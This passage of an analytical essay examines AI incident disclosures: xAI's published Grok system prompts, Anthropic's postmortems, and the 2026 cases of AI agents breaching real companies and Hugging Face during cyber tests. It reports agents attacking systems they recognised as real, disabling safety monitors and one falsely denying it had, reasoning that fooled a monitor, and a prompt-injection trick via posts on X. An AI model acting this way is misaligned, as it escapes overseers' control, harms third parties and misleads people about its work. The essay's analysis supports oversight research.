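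Blaming an unnamed insider was convenient for xAI, much as blaming Tay's users was for Microsoft. xAI didn't tell what Allspaw called the second story, which would have had to explain why one person could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions in the middle of the night, three months after another had done much the same. The promise to publish Grok's system prompts was more valuable than the explanation because it gave outsiders something to check.

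### What outsiders can do with a published prompt

The simplest way to use a published system prompt is to read it, and the failure of Google's Gemini image generator shows how useful this might be. Raghavan mentioned only "tuning", but the AI Futures Project attributes the failure to a line in the prompt that asked for different genders and ethnicities wherever the user hadn't specified them. If Google had published that line at launch, someone would probably have asked how it would affect pictures of Vikings.

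Readers can also follow changes to the prompts, because GitHub keeps each published version with its date and marks the lines that differ from the version before. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces xAI's edits over one week in July 2025, when the company removed an instruction about political incorrectness, added a similar one, and dropped another that gave Grok a dry sense of humour and allowed it to be vulgar. An outsider can use this record to match a change in behaviour to a change in wording, provided that xAI publishes the wording when it starts to use it.

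Outsiders can compare the published prompt with one extracted from the live system, usually by asking the model to recite its instructions. Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025) contains a text that a user obtained on grok.com on 4 May 2025, ten days before the incident. It opens with "You are Grok 3 built by xAI" and lists Grok's abilities, beginning with analysing X profiles, reading uploaded files and searching the web. The prompt that xAI published later that month has the same opening words and lists the same three abilities in the same order.

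After that the two texts differ. Next, the published one covers Grok's memory of past conversations, while the extracted one covers generating and editing images. The difference may be innocent, because xAI published a template in which some lines apply only under certain conditions. The memory lines, for example, appear in a user's prompt only if memory is switched on. But xAI might also have added those lines after 4 May, and the two texts alone don't show which explanation is right.

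The early date makes the match more convincing, since xAI had not yet published any prompts and Grok couldn't have found the text on GitHub. Later extractions are weaker evidence because Grok can search the web. In July a user seemed to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a model available only on a $300-a-month plan. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, realised that Heavy might have searched for the ordinary Grok 4's prompt and returned it instead.

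This comparison reveals almost nothing about the events of 14 May because it covers the assistant on grok.com, while the failure occurred in the reply bot on X, which has its own prompt. A match also shows only that the published text is part of what the model receives. The model could reproduce that text correctly and still omit other instructions, particularly if the prompt told it to keep them hidden.

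A published prompt is much easier to prove incomplete than complete. If several people extract the same instruction, word for word, in separate conversations, and that day's published version doesn't contain it, they have good evidence of an omission. An admission by the company is stronger evidence. To prove that a published prompt is complete, an independent party would need the entire timestamped input that xAI's servers passed to the model for a particular reply, and would have to compare it with the version published at that moment. xAI could have released such a record for one of the replies of 14 May. Privacy would have been a weak objection, because the question and answer were already public.

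Without such records, readers depend on a company's reluctance to lie. The AI Futures Project thinks this is usually enough, because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence, and a whistleblower might expose a forged prompt. That seems reasonable for deliberate forgery, but a reluctance to lie offers less protection when a company publishes a genuine prompt and then fails to update it.

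### What the prompt leaves out

Even a complete and current prompt only partly determines Grok's answers. In April 2025 tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said it hadn't changed the prompt. The Decoder suspected that the company was using further training or some other control. The tests don't prove this, since Grok also draws on posts and web pages that change from day to day, but nobody could rule it out by reading the prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about these other controls.

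The AI Futures Project worries more about companies changing a model's opinions through training than through its system prompt. An impulsive executive will edit the prompt, because retraining takes weeks or months, but a patient company could use training to shift those opinions far more subtly. The group therefore wants other companies to publish a document like OpenAI's Model Spec in addition to their system prompts.

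Other text reaches the model with each request. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, so different users received different prompts. Search results can also introduce instructions. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer demonstrated that anyone could post an instruction on X beside an invented word, and Grok would then obey it whenever a user typed that word. His example made Grok answer with a haiku praising a product called Glif. Willison, who described both findings, called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for this kind of attack. Publishing xAI's prompts on GitHub could not have revealed Stelzer's instruction, because it came from a post on X and not from xAI.

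xAI also puts filters in front of the model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) mentions a new "input filter model", a separate system that screens what users send, and its workings don't appear in the prompt either.

xAI's GitHub repository has never covered all of its products. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that the repository held prompts for the Grok 3 and Grok 4 assistants, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, along with text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers. That list does not include Grok's personas, among them a therapist, a romantic anime character and a conspiracy theorist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed their prompts. One of them instructed the persona to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

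### The Holocaust answer

On 15 May 2025, the day of xAI's statement, Grok expressed doubt that six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust. It attributed the number to "mainstream" sources and suggested that somebody might have manipulated it for political reasons. xAI reportedly blamed the same unauthorized change, though The Decoder wrote on 19 May that the company hadn't clarified whether the change and Grok's answer were connected. By 21 May, Grok was again answering from mainstream academic sources.

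The inserted instruction could plausibly have caused Grok's Holocaust answer too. If Grok's account of the instruction is roughly right, it required Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives about South Africa, and Grok may have applied that scepticism to other subjects. However, Grok had stopped raising South Africa within hours on 14 May, so if the same instruction caused the Holocaust answer a day later, some of it must have remained in place. A dated history of the prompt for those two days would have helped to settle this, but xAI hadn't yet begun to publish one.

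The published text also suggested a second possible cause. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* pointed out that it told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". xAI had approved this instruction, which might have encouraged the same kind of answer even if no rogue insider had been involved. Publication therefore gave outsiders good reason to question xAI's explanation, but they could not use the text to settle the question.

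### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In early July xAI changed the prompt again. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July that Grok now had instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. The prompt also included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. That same day, the bot on X was producing antisemitic posts and calling itself "MechaHitler".

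Because the prompt was public, the cause looked obvious. Willison's best guess was that these two lines were responsible. On 9 July xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims, which seemed to support his guess.

xAI then published an explanation that blamed different lines. According to the text reproduced by Willison (2025), its engineers had run "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation here means removing an instruction and observing whether the behaviour goes away. They identified three culprits. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these instructions had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to go along with whatever was already in a thread,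 including hate speech.

This account is much better than the one xAI gave in May. The company quoted the instructions it blamed, described how it had found them, and gave a believable explanation of how they caused the failure, since a bot that must match the tone of a hateful thread will write hateful replies. But Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the sentence about offending the politically correct and didn't find it. In May xAI had promised to let the public review every change. Less than two months later, by xAI's own account, Grok was running on an instruction the public had never seen, so outsiders who trusted the repository had been studying a different prompt from the one in use.

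Some users had already grown suspicious. In *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz reproduced an exchange in which one user noticed that Grok's answers had shifted while the published prompts "haven't changed", and guessed that the search results fed to the model were responsible. Willison blamed xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand. He recommended that the company automatically publish each new prompt when it goes into use, so that no one could forget.

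xAI's later edits at least suggest that it believed its own finding. On 12 July it added a line allowing politically incorrect answers if they were well substantiated, which is very close to the one it had deleted three days earlier. A company that still thought the deleted line was to blame would hardly have done this. (Neumann and colleagues write that xAI attributed the July posts to "unauthorized changes", but they seem to have confused July with May.)

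The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, made the more basic objection that it is credulous to blame a prompt at all, because a small change of wording doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If he is right, xAI's experiments found the trigger, but Grok was so easy to trigger because of how xAI trained it. Ablating the prompt can't detect that, because it leaves the model unchanged.

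### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that his views "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". The Decoder (2025) reported similar searches on abortion and immigration.

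Willison found no instruction to defer to Musk, though that would have been the simplest explanation and, after February, a plausible one. He asked Grok 4 for its system prompt and then for the instructions to its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to users who explicitly asked, so he saw little sign that xAI was hiding anything.

He guessed instead that the model had inferred whose opinion to consult from the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. A small experiment supported this guess. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok 4 ran ordinary searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. Another user had seen it search for Grok's own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". The model seemed to search for an opinion to give as its own, and Musk's was one of those it found.

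xAI gave essentially the same explanation on 15 July. It had also found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and came back with "MechaHitler", which had become a popular joke. The company changed the prompt to deal with both problems, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact edits. One told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to search for information about its own identity or preferences, and xAI soon added the words "even when asked".

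Reading the prompt helped more here than in the other two cases, because it let Willison reject the obvious explanation within a day. However, he used a prompt extracted from the live system, so he might have done as well without xAI's public repository. Grok 4 also displayed its searches, which made the behaviour easier to notice. The GitHub repository was most useful afterwards, as a record of the repair. Like OpenAI's late-night edit to ChatGPT's prompt in April, the repair did not change the model's training.

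### The repository in 2026

xAI has largely stopped updating the repository. By late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page gave 2 September as the date of its last update. There was at least one more, on 18 November, the day after the date on the model card for Grok 4.1. xAI's page still showed that November date in September 2026, almost ten months later, although the company had updated several of its other repositories in August and September. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, an independent listing from the end of May 2026, also put the last change about six months earlier.

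It is unlikely that xAI had nothing to publish, since it edited one prompt on three separate days in a single week of July 2025 and has released new models since. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection maintained by outsiders, includes an unconfirmed text that it presents as the prompt for Grok 4.2, a later model than any that xAI's repository is known to cover. People who want to know Grok's current instructions are again extracting them, as they were in February 2025.

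The process for public feedback has worked no better. xAI had invited feedback on every change, and GitHub lets anyone open an "issue" to comment or complain. The number of open issues rose from 46 in autumn 2025 to 66 in September 2026.

An abandoned repository can mislead people more than no repository would, because visitors may mistake an old prompt for the current one. xAI could avoid this with a sentence at the top listing the models and dates each file applies to.

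### Other developers' prompts

xAI was not the first developer to publish its prompts. Anthropic released the one for Claude 3 in March 2024 and has published prompts regularly since August of that year, according to the Future of Life Institute. When the institute compared eight developers in November 2025, Anthropic and xAI were the only two that disclosed the system prompts of their leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not.

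| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular publication since | August 2024 | May 2025 |
| What prompted it | No particular incident | The "white genocide" replies |
| Products covered | Claude's website and mobile apps | Grok assistants, the bot on X, the feature that explains posts, text added to developers' requests |
| Known omissions | Descriptions of Claude's tools; the coding tool Claude Code and the work assistant Cowork | Personas; an instruction blamed for the July posts |
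| Record of changes | Dated versions for each model | Line-by-line history on GitHub |
| Latest known update | By September 2026 | November 2025 |

xAI chose the better format. Anthropic puts its prompts on ordinary web pages, and Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, had to turn them into a GitHub-style history himself before he could compare versions line by line. But Anthropic has kept going. In the same post, from April 2026, he called it the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, so he either overlooked xAI or no longer counted it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found in September that Anthropic was still posting new prompts and keeping the old ones available.

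Some developers disclose prompts for their programming tools but not for their chatbots. For example, Willison has quoted the basic instructions that OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 in its coding tool Codex. This does little to help the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT. Anthropic does the reverse, disclosing prompts for its chatbot but not for its programming tools.

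## How developers find the cause of a failure, and why their explanations change

xAI's experiments linked Grok's antisemitic posts to three lines in its system prompt. Engineers can often trace a fault in a prompt or in software like this. They find the change that introduced it, reproduce the failure, and undo the change. They can't do the same with a model's disposition, its tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. Training leaves a disposition somewhere in the model's weights, and no line of code contains it, so developers have to infer it from what the model did and from experiments. Anthropic has published detailed investigations of both kinds, and in the second it changed its mind about the cause.

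### Tracing a software fault

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It didn't open an investigation until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent. It found three separate faults in its serving software.

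| Fault | Effect | Models and dates | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Server misconfiguration | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not given |
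| Compiler bug | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, until 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly some Sonnet 4 | Not given |

More people noticed the problem than the percentages suggest. While the routing error lasted, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same servers as the first, so some people got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong.

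The compiler bug took the most investigation. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), then chooses among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token when it ran on TPUs, a type of chip designed by Google. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the most likely token could differ between steps. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding another fault, in an approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which occasionally returned completely wrong results.

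This fault appeared only with certain models and batch sizes. It also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers investigating it eventually isolated it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on TPUs, and sent that code to the engineers who had developed the shortcut.

A test like that is about the best evidence of a cause there can be, because other people can run it. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, though, and undid the change there as a precaution. It also denied ever lowering Claude's quality because of demand or server load. The three bugs offer another explanation for the complaints, which makes the denial more plausible but can't prove it.

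Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system spread requests across servers made the routing error much worse. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them to the change.

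Anthropic attributed the problem to a software fault throughout its investigation, but revised its public account of the extent as it learned more. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted a notice of 9 September in which the company said the routing error affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025). In its postmortem of 17 September, it reported that the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected had peaked at 16%.

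### Anthropic's first account of the breaches

The failures Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 were much more serious. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July and by the next day had found that Claude models had breached three organizations. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

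The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration in the test environment, which came from an outside firm called Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

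Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The models had been told they were offline, so Anthropic thought they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The company was cautiously encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

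The same post contained evidence against this judgement. Opus 4.7 recognized in its written reasoning that the company's system was real, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, then concluded again that the internet was simulated. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour. Anthropic therefore knew in July that the models had behaved badly, but gave this less weight than the misconfiguration.

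### The revised account

Anthropic first revised its July position in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, where it said it no longer believed that the incidents were "operational issues alone". It named two faults in the models but said it was still investigating whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. On 9 September Anthropic published a full assessment that included a fourth incident.

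| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, the earliest in April 2026 | Four, the earliest in January 2026 |
| Records searched | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Main explanation | Open internet access, which the models mistook for part of a simulation | Open internet access, together with biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Damage by Opus 4.7 | Extracted credentials and access to a database | Also the deletion of a user's account |
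| The research model's decision to stop | A possible sign that newer models behave better | Possibly luck |

Anthropic used "biased reasoning" to mean that a model interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what it was doing, and "recklessness" to mean that a model kept trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic's July review missed the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems, because the AI agent selecting transcripts for the review had missed a batch. Staff found the batch in August while collecting records for METR, which SecurityWeek describes as the independent organization now investigating the incidents. Without METR's involvement, Anthropic might have gone on reporting only three incidents. After finding the batch, Anthropic ran the much larger search and found no other case as serious.

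### Testing what the models believed

The July explanation depended on what Mythos 5 believed, and the evidence for that was its chain of thought, where it repeatedly called the internet a simulation. To test whether the model could recognize a real system, Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. These copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified a result as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but did so far less often during the task.

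Anthropic then used resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, change something it has read, and run it many times to see whether its actions change. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead because it thought the internet was fake, signs that the internet was real should have made it stop. Anthropic added such signs just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%, which is the best evidence against the July explanation.

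When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system was on the public internet, however, Mythos 5 never went on to publish the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model seems to have acted despite serious doubt and held back only when that doubt was removed.

In another experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic found the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model, and suspects that a model's recent activity makes it more likely to continue what it was doing.

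The two models had failed in different ways, which the single verdict in July had obscured. Opus 4.7's main failure was that it never checked whether it had permission. When questioned during reruns of its attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. Adding further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it acted against the company, from 69% of runs to 67%. A notice on the company's system refusing access cut the figure to about 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

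The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognized the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped later in some of the other runs, but Anthropic couldn't say how often.

Some of the new evidence supports the original explanation. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. In the fourth incident, the early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. Anthropic still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, and the lack of a way out helps explain why they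 went looking for other targets, but neither explains why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had recognized as real.

### The trouble with asking the model

In September Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said. Anthropic already knew about the problem Ezell and colleagues had described with chains of thought, but it attributed the limits of its first analysis to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

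Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's offline monitors, which use another AI model to review transcripts after the event. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the record of the incident, it flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the company removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated had apparently led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed.

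Direct questions were not much more reliable. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also tried interpretability tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool's description suggested that the environment was real. But this tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treated the finding as weak evidence.

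The resampling experiments also have weaknesses. They restart a model partway through a transcript in which it may already have behaved badly, which could encourage it to continue doing so. AI models graded most of the results, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check them all. A comparison between two versions of a transcript is more trustworthy than any single percentage, because a grader's errors should affect both versions similarly. Somewhat surprisingly after what happened in July, Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions more than resampling or interpretability, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two.

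These experiments also don't show where the dispositions came from. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms had appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of the training episodes it examined, but they didn't become more common as training went on. In the August post, it had described training a model on 80 tasks that could be solved by cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems, while the company's released models did nothing as serious. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's sycophancy likewise identifies reward signals as a plausible cause without demonstrating that they were responsible.

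### Why operational explanations come first

Anthropic published its first account a week after starting its review, and the second took almost six more weeks. This difference in time alone would make early accounts more likely to focus on operational causes. An engineer can quickly check whether a test machine has internet access, but finding out why a model ignored the evidence takes hundreds of reruns and much debate about how to interpret them.

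Operational faults are usually easier to fix. A company can seal a test environment without touching the model, but changing a model's disposition requires further training, which may not work. Even so, the operational repairs in this case led Anthropic to suspend external security tests of unreleased models and pause its riskier training for several weeks. Operational faults also do less damage to a company's reputation. The misconfiguration affected one firm's test environments, whereas a reckless model might act recklessly anywhere. In September, Anthropic argued that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use and that the safeguards on its released models would help to contain it, an argument it had hardly needed to make in July.

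A company's explanation can change without any dishonesty, because a company that looks first where it can get answers fastest will tend to find operational causes first. OpenAI's explanations for GPT-4o followed a similar order. An employee pointed to the system prompt days before the company explained the changes in training.

The first explanation tends to last, though. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) repeated the "configuration error" explanation on 31 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, still gave misconfigured test environments as the cause on 1 September, the day after Anthropic named the faults in its models. Anthropic had promised to update the July post if any details changed, but after the August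 post came out, the July post still contained the original conclusion, and its only correction was to the name of an evaluation.

Readers can also interpret the revision more generously. Anthropic presented the July post as its current understanding and said it was arranging an outside review. The post also urged other developers to check their own tests, a warning they would not have had if Anthropic had waited until September to publish. Anthropic then changed its explanation to one that reflected worse on its models, admitted its mistake, and released the Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers could test its analysis. Companies will have less reason to publish corrections if readers treat every correction as proof of earlier deception.

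This is largely persuasive, but haste doesn't excuse a confident account as well as it excuses an incomplete one. Anthropic could have reported the misconfiguration in July and left open how much the models were to blame. Instead, it ranked the two in a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It was also under pressure by the time it revised the account. Casar (2026), a US congressman, had sent the company questions on 10 August, and on 2 September he called its answers "insufficient" and complained that it had not released the logs he requested. METR was also about to examine the transcripts. A company that expects an outside investigation has a strong reason to find its own mistakes first, so the revision can't be attributed to good faith alone.

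### OpenAI's unexplained incidents

OpenAI avoided a premature verdict in its 20 October 2026 report on two incidents. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) dates them to 3 and 6 October. In the first, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been told not to send messages on the company's workplace chat, switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. In the second, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor during a coding job and then told the user that it hadn't. Both were internal jobs, and Ghaffary (2026) noted in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected.

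OpenAI found that it had failed to ensure monitoring covered the new jobs its agents launched. It had seen several other cases of agents starting such jobs with monitoring off, and it updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. But it didn't attribute the agents' behaviour to this gap, and wrote that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

OpenAI is considering two explanations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may have a specific tendency to evade it. The second would be far more worrying, because a model with that tendency might also evade oversight in ways that are harder to notice. Astra's false denial fits the second explanation better but doesn't prove it, since a model can misdescribe its work for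 other reasons.

To determine whether the agents were interpreting instructions too loosely or trying to evade monitoring, OpenAI plans to run paired evaluations, rerun the agents from the same point in their work, and examine the models' internal activity. A paired evaluation might give an agent the same ambiguous instruction in two jobs. In one, the agent could read it as permission to remove a safety monitor, and in the other, as permission to remove an equally important component. If the agent removed both about equally often, it would probably be interpreting instructions too loosely. If it removed the monitor much more often, evasion would be the better explanation. OpenAI has been open about not knowing which explanation is right, and that openness will be much more useful if it publishes the results, especially if they point to evasion.

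## Checking OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident against other evidence

OpenAI's October report relies entirely on the company's own records, a weakness it shares with most of the accounts described so far. But readers can check OpenAI's account of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident against two others. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face recorded much of what they did there, and outside researchers later examined the agents' transcripts.

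### Six weeks of disclosures

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the incident first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and told law enforcement, and it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It didn't know whose agents were responsible, and it wrongly guessed that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely available model without safeguards.

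The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruder, and on 21 July it admitted this publicly. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* compares the two companies' disclosures, which it says describe one intrusion "from opposite ends".

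In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had found anomalous activity but didn't say when, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had taken several days to connect its agents to the attack. OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them. The dates OpenAI published in August support Reuters's account of the delay.

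Hugging Face released a technical postmortem in late July. Willison (2026) called it extremely detailed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a post named after it, and noted that OpenAI had yet to explain its side. OpenAI gave a fuller chronology on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison (2026) wrote it up from the video in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

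On 26 August, OpenAI released its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and the METR and Redwood report to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

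### How long OpenAI took

OpenAI's August report contains enough dates to calculate its disclosure lag, but the answer depends on where one starts counting.

| Date | Event | Days until OpenAI's admission on 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 56 |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents in the cybersecurity test | 24 |
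| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server | 16 |
| 13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face ended | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion | 1 |

The last figure, one day, is the fairest measure of OpenAI's willingness to disclose, and it is quick. But OpenAI had little choice, because Hugging Face had already published its notice and gone to law enforcement, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. Regardless of what the law required, the disclosure was closer to forced than voluntary.

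The longer lags mostly measure missed chances to prevent the intrusion, since OpenAI could not have disclosed the July intrusion in May. After the June alert, responders found that agents in the test were using the internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the server, and responders discovered how much control the agents had gained over it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

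OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board in early July, although its responders had found it on 27 June. This is one of the report's most damaging admissions, and OpenAI disclosed it late. Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk includes neither the May sighting nor the June alert. Even in the August report, the introduction dates OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity to 19 July and mentions only that "some early signals" could have led to a faster response. The report describes those signals only several pages later.

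### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they began a week before the Black Hat talk. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

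The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models had taken part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid anything or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the question about the test. It also set the period under investigation, which formally ran from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the material came from 7 July or later, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the period as 7–13 July.

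The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the chain of thought. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A company that chooses which transcripts to provide can leave out the worst ones. For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators objected in a draft that the set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which duplicated the first set. It had found these with a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test the collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript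 in which an agent had written each one. METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the collection captured a little over 90% of that activity. This is good evidence that OpenAI hadn't withheld a large part of the record for that week.

The analysis of the transcripts is less reliable than the collection. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, read most of them. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the model's work but wasn't confident it would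 have caught any.

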